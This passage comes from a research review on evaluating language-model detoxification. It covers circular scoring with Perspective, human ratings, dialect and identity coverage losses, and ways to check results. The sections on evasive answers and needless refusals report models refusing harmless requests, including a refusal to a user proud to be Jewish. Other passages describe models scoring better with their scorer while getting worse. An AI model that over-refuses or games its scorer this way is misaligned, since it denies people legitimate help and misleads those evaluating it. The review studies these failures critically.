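| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on the scorer's labels | 10 | 2 | 38 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained on accurate labels | 10 | 40 | 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the scorer's own labels reduces toxicity by 88% as measured by that scorer. People would see a fall of only 20%, because dismissive replies have replaced the friendly mentions. The scorer also ranks the two trained models in the wrong order. Testing on more prompts wouldn't correct these errors, because the scorer would repeat them.

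Perspective's errors on text that names a group are a real example of this mistake. Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular practice that extends well beyond single experiments, in which researchers labelled datasets with Perspective, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective or benchmarks it had labelled.

An evaluation can also be partly circular. Li and colleagues scored their multilingual models with Perspective, which hadn't labelled the training pairs. But the probe used to steer the rejected continuations was trained on comments from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so it may share some of Perspective's errors.

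### Human ratings of detoxified models

Welbl and colleagues ran the main early test of whether people agree with the scores. They used three methods to detoxify a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, using a separate classifier to pick the mildest of up to four continuations, and steering the model with PPLM. With all three combined, the share of prompts that produced at least one flagged continuation fell from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% for nontoxic ones.

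For each version of the model, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations. Welbl and colleagues had oversampled high-scoring text, so they weighted the ratings to compensate.

Human ratings confirmed that detoxification had worked, since model versions with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower toxicity ratings too. But the scores and ratings did not match for continuations that scored above 0.75, most of which raters judged nontoxic after strong detoxification.

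That finding is less secure for the most heavily detoxified version, which had only three continuations in the top band. Even if raters had judged all three nontoxic, the true share of toxic text in the band could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The evidence from the other versions is better, though the top band was meant to hold at most about 45 of the 300 samples.

Detoxifying a model can raise the share of a scorer's flags that are false, even if the scorer's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model writes 10,000 continuations, of which 400 are toxic. The scorer flags three-quarters of the toxic ones and 1% of the rest, which gives 300 correct flags and 96 false ones. If detoxification leaves only 20 toxic continuations, the same scorer gives 15 correct flags and about 100 false ones. The share of false flags rises from 24% to 87%.

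Further training to push the number of flags towards zero would now remove about seven harmless texts for every toxic one. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the score further would make much difference to people, and warn that it might only increase the side effects.

Some of those side effects could affect text about gay people. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those flagged for scoring above 0.5. After the strictest filtering of the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Some of these flags were right, since about a third of the 50 "gay" continuations that a researcher checked were toxic.

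### Lost topics and dialects

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models could still predict human-written text, using loss per token, which is higher when a model gives the actual text a lower probability. The strictest filter, which discarded 78% of the training documents, raised the loss by 0.17 on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and by 0.9 on those it scored at 0.5 or more. Some of the second increase is expected, because a detoxified model should give toxic text a lower probability.

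The increases in loss for particular groups are harder to justify. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among the four ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. The original model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets associated with white speakers, and filtering widened that gap.

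Perspective's scores and human ratings also differed on dialect. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the filtered model with tweets, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the others. Average human toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. The original model had shown the same pattern. A developer who relied on Perspective might keep training to close a gap that doesn't appear in the human ratings, and make the model worse at African American English.

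*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) asked crowd workers to choose between continuations from GPT-2 and from detoxified models. Every detoxification method reduced toxicity but usually also lowered the quality of the text, more so for prompts in African American English. The detoxified models tended to change the subject. With one method, GeDi, workers preferred the detoxified continuation for staying on topic only half as often when prompts were in African American English as when they were in white-aligned English.

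Welbl's raters, by contrast, saw differences of at most 4 percentage points in whether text was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt. They rated continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, which come from general web text. An average over such prompts could easily hide a problem with one dialect.

Loss can hide problems as well. Suppose a filter rejects nearly all text about female actors but always lets through at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. The filtered model will then produce a text of $n$ tokens with at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability, so

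$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le -\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.18 per token. The strictest training filter raises the loss on the cleanest documents by about as much, yet this model would almost never mention a female actor. A small rise in loss therefore isn't evidence of safety, though a large rise is good evidence of harm.

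None of these models learned from preference pairs, so only some of the findings apply to models that did. The rise in false positives should appear with any method that removes real toxicity faster than false positives. If the scorer used for testing also chose the pairs, false positives might fall too, because the model would stop writing the harmless text that causes them. The test results would then look better even though the model had become worse.

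The size of the coverage losses from data filtering probably doesn't carry over to preference tuning. A model trained on filtered data isn't trained on most of the discarded text, while preference tuning starts with a model that has already learned from it. A preference-tuned model may still predict text about a group quite well but avoid producing it, so it is more important to examine what the model writes.

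### Evasive answers and needless refusals

A model can also lower its toxicity score by saying less. Kim and Lee tested for this in *Adversarial DPO* by having GPT-4 judge whether each reply was toxic, whether it was coherent and whether it was evasive. They used ordinary conversations and hostile ones in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Their method adds a deliberately toxic reply to each preference pair, so they first fine-tuned one version of the model on some toxic dialogues. The table compares both starting models with their tuned versions.

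| Model | Toxic, hostile chats | Evasive, hostile chats | Evasive, ordinary chats | Coherent, ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First starting model | 4.7% | 35.1% | 9.4% | 91.3% |
| After DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 23.7% | 81.5% |
| Second starting model, with toxic dialogues | 13.3% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 98.5% |
| After DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 87.7% |
| After adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% | 98.0% |

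DPO did best on toxicity, but it made both models much more evasive, even in ordinary conversations, where no more than 0.2% of the starting models' replies were toxic. In one example, a user who has lost their job threatens to burn down the boss's house. The DPO model responds evasively by asking the user to explain the question, while the adversarial version argues against violence and suggests talking to a friend.

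Kim and Lee think DPO favours evasive replies because they are a safe compromise when the reasons for choosing and rejecting responses are mixed. Their method avoids most of the evasion but produces a few more toxic replies. The hostile test set has 772 entries, so 1.2% is about nine replies and 0.2% is one or two. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad those replies are, and the percentages don't measure that.

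This study also includes a partial human check of preference-tuned models, in which three graduate students labelled 300 randomly chosen responses. GPT-4's labels matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.776 out of 1, which is moderate agreement. This single figure doesn't show whether GPT-4's errors favoured one training method. A difference of about eight toxic replies could easily be due to those errors, but the large increases in evasiveness are harder to explain that way.

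Over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, is a more obvious form of the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to training on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to refuse when it meets cues from those requests, and some of those cues are harmless. A refusal is a good alternative to an insult, but if most of the chosen responses in detoxification data were refusals, the model might likewise learn to refuse whenever a sensitive subject comes up.

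Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models for both over-refusal and unsafe answers to toxic prompts. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), and refusing more often was neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. On OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless prompts that sound risky, Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones, while Qwen2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%.

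Some of the refusals involved harmless text about identity. Of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of those about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% overall. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. These models had gone through broad safety training, so the audit can't show how many such refusals would result from training on detoxification pairs alone. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to current models.

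### Which check finds which problem

| Check | What it can reveal | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out scorer, which had no role in training | Gains that depend on one scorer's mistakes | Scorers often share training data and errors |
| Blind human rating | Mistakes that several scorers share, and poor or off-topic text | Slow and expensive, especially when toxicity is rare |
| Separate results for ambiguous cases | Gains that depend on how disputed responses count | Needs a definition of "ambiguous" fixed in advance |
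| Results at several thresholds | Rankings that hold only at one cut-off | Leaves the scorer's underlying mistakes in place |
| Harmless prompts | Evasion and over-refusal | Results depend heavily on the prompts |

The choice of harmless prompts can reverse which of two models refuses more often. On the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and Teuken-7B refused 4.6%. On XSTest, another over-refusal benchmark, Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% and Teuken-7B refused 11.1%.

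Checking results with a held-out scorer takes little extra work if the researchers have kept the models' output. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used one classifier as the reward for reinforcement learning and another to report toxicity. It then scored new continuations of 500 prompts with both of these and two more. The most successful methods far outperformed ordinary training under all four classifiers, but the size of the advantage varied. One method reduced toxicity about fourfold according to the main classifier and about tenfold according to two of the others. These results support the ranking of the methods better than any exact percentage.

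A second scorer is much less useful if it was trained on the same labels as the first. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) scored a sample of its results with both Detoxify and Perspective and found nearly identical rankings. But Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, so both could easily raise the same false alarms. OpenAI's moderation tool gives a more independent comparison. *Get more for less* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.60 between its scores and Perspective's on 10,000 texts, so either score accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other. When the two conflict, it is hard to decide which to trust, particularly as their policies differ.

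Using a general language model as the judge doesn't remove that difficulty. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two such judges and found that their over-refusal rates for the models correlated at 0.99, but their unsafe-answer rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's unsafe-answer rate was about ten times the other's (1.12% and 0.11%). The judges differed most over partial help and answers with disclaimers, which a middle label would cover.

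One of the researchers then read 50 responses on which the judges supposedly disagreed, and agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. If the judges had disagreed on all 50, those two counts could total at most 50, since a person can agree with only one of two conflicting labels. The judges must have agreed on at least 38 of the responses, so this check is weak evidence of which one handles disputed answers better.

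Human raters can catch mistakes that all the scorers share, but they need to read a lot of text to find rare failures. If 0.5% of a model's responses are toxic, a random sample of 300 responses has a 22% chance of containing no toxic ones. Oversampling high-scoring text helps raters find false alarms. It helps less with finding toxic text that the scorer misses, because fewer samples come from the low-scoring majority.

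Asking raters about more than toxicity is also useful. In *Whispering Experts* (2024), five people compared each pair of continuations from models with and without AURA, a method that dampens neurons linked to toxicity. Coherence dropped more often in the continuations that AURA had made less toxic, which toxicity ratings alone would not have shown.

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, found that raters preferred freer rewrites overall, but not for strongly harmful texts. The 31 raters compared two rewrites of each of 60 harmful texts without knowing how the model had produced them. One rewrite changed only the marked harmful words, and the other could change the whole sentence. The freer rewrite won on 39 texts, the narrower one on 15, and six had no clear winner. Among the 30 texts Park had classed as mild, the freer rewrite won 26 to 1. Among the 30 classed as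 strong, the narrower one won 14 to 13.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also preferred the freer rewrites overall, but their choices did not reflect the difference between the mild and strong groups. Raters' reasons help explain why neither approach always won. People who picked the freer rewrite most often said the other left in too much harm, while those who picked the narrower one most often objected to unnecessary changes. Park tested rewriting, not preference tuning, and nobody independently checked the division into mild and strong, but the results still give reason to look beyond the average.

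Park reports the six undecided texts separately, which is good practice, but the rule for calling a text decided is quite loose. A rewrite won if it got more votes than either the other rewrite or "no clear difference", so 11 votes from 31 raters could be enough. A stricter rule would probably have moved some of the 54 decided texts into the ambiguous group.

How ambiguous responses are counted can also decide which model looks safer. Suppose raters label 2% of model A's responses toxic and 8% ambiguous, and 4% of model B's toxic and 1% ambiguous. Model A has the lower toxicity rate if ambiguous responses count as nontoxic (2% against 4%), but the higher rate if they count as toxic (10% against 5%). Reporting all the percentages lets readers apply their own standard. But a developer could still make a model look better by classing some of its toxic responses as ambiguous, so the rule for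 what counts as ambiguous needs to be public before rating starts.

Reporting several thresholds takes little extra work, because researchers can recount saved scores without running the scorer again. They can still do this with old Perspective scores after the service closes. One model might have 4% of its responses above 0.5 and 0.5% above 0.7, while another has 3% above 0.5 and 2% above 0.7. The second model looks safer at 0.5, but the first looks safer at 0.7. However, if the scorer gives a friendly mention of a gay couple a score of 0.82, it counts as toxic at both thresholds, and only a different scorer or a person can find the mistake.
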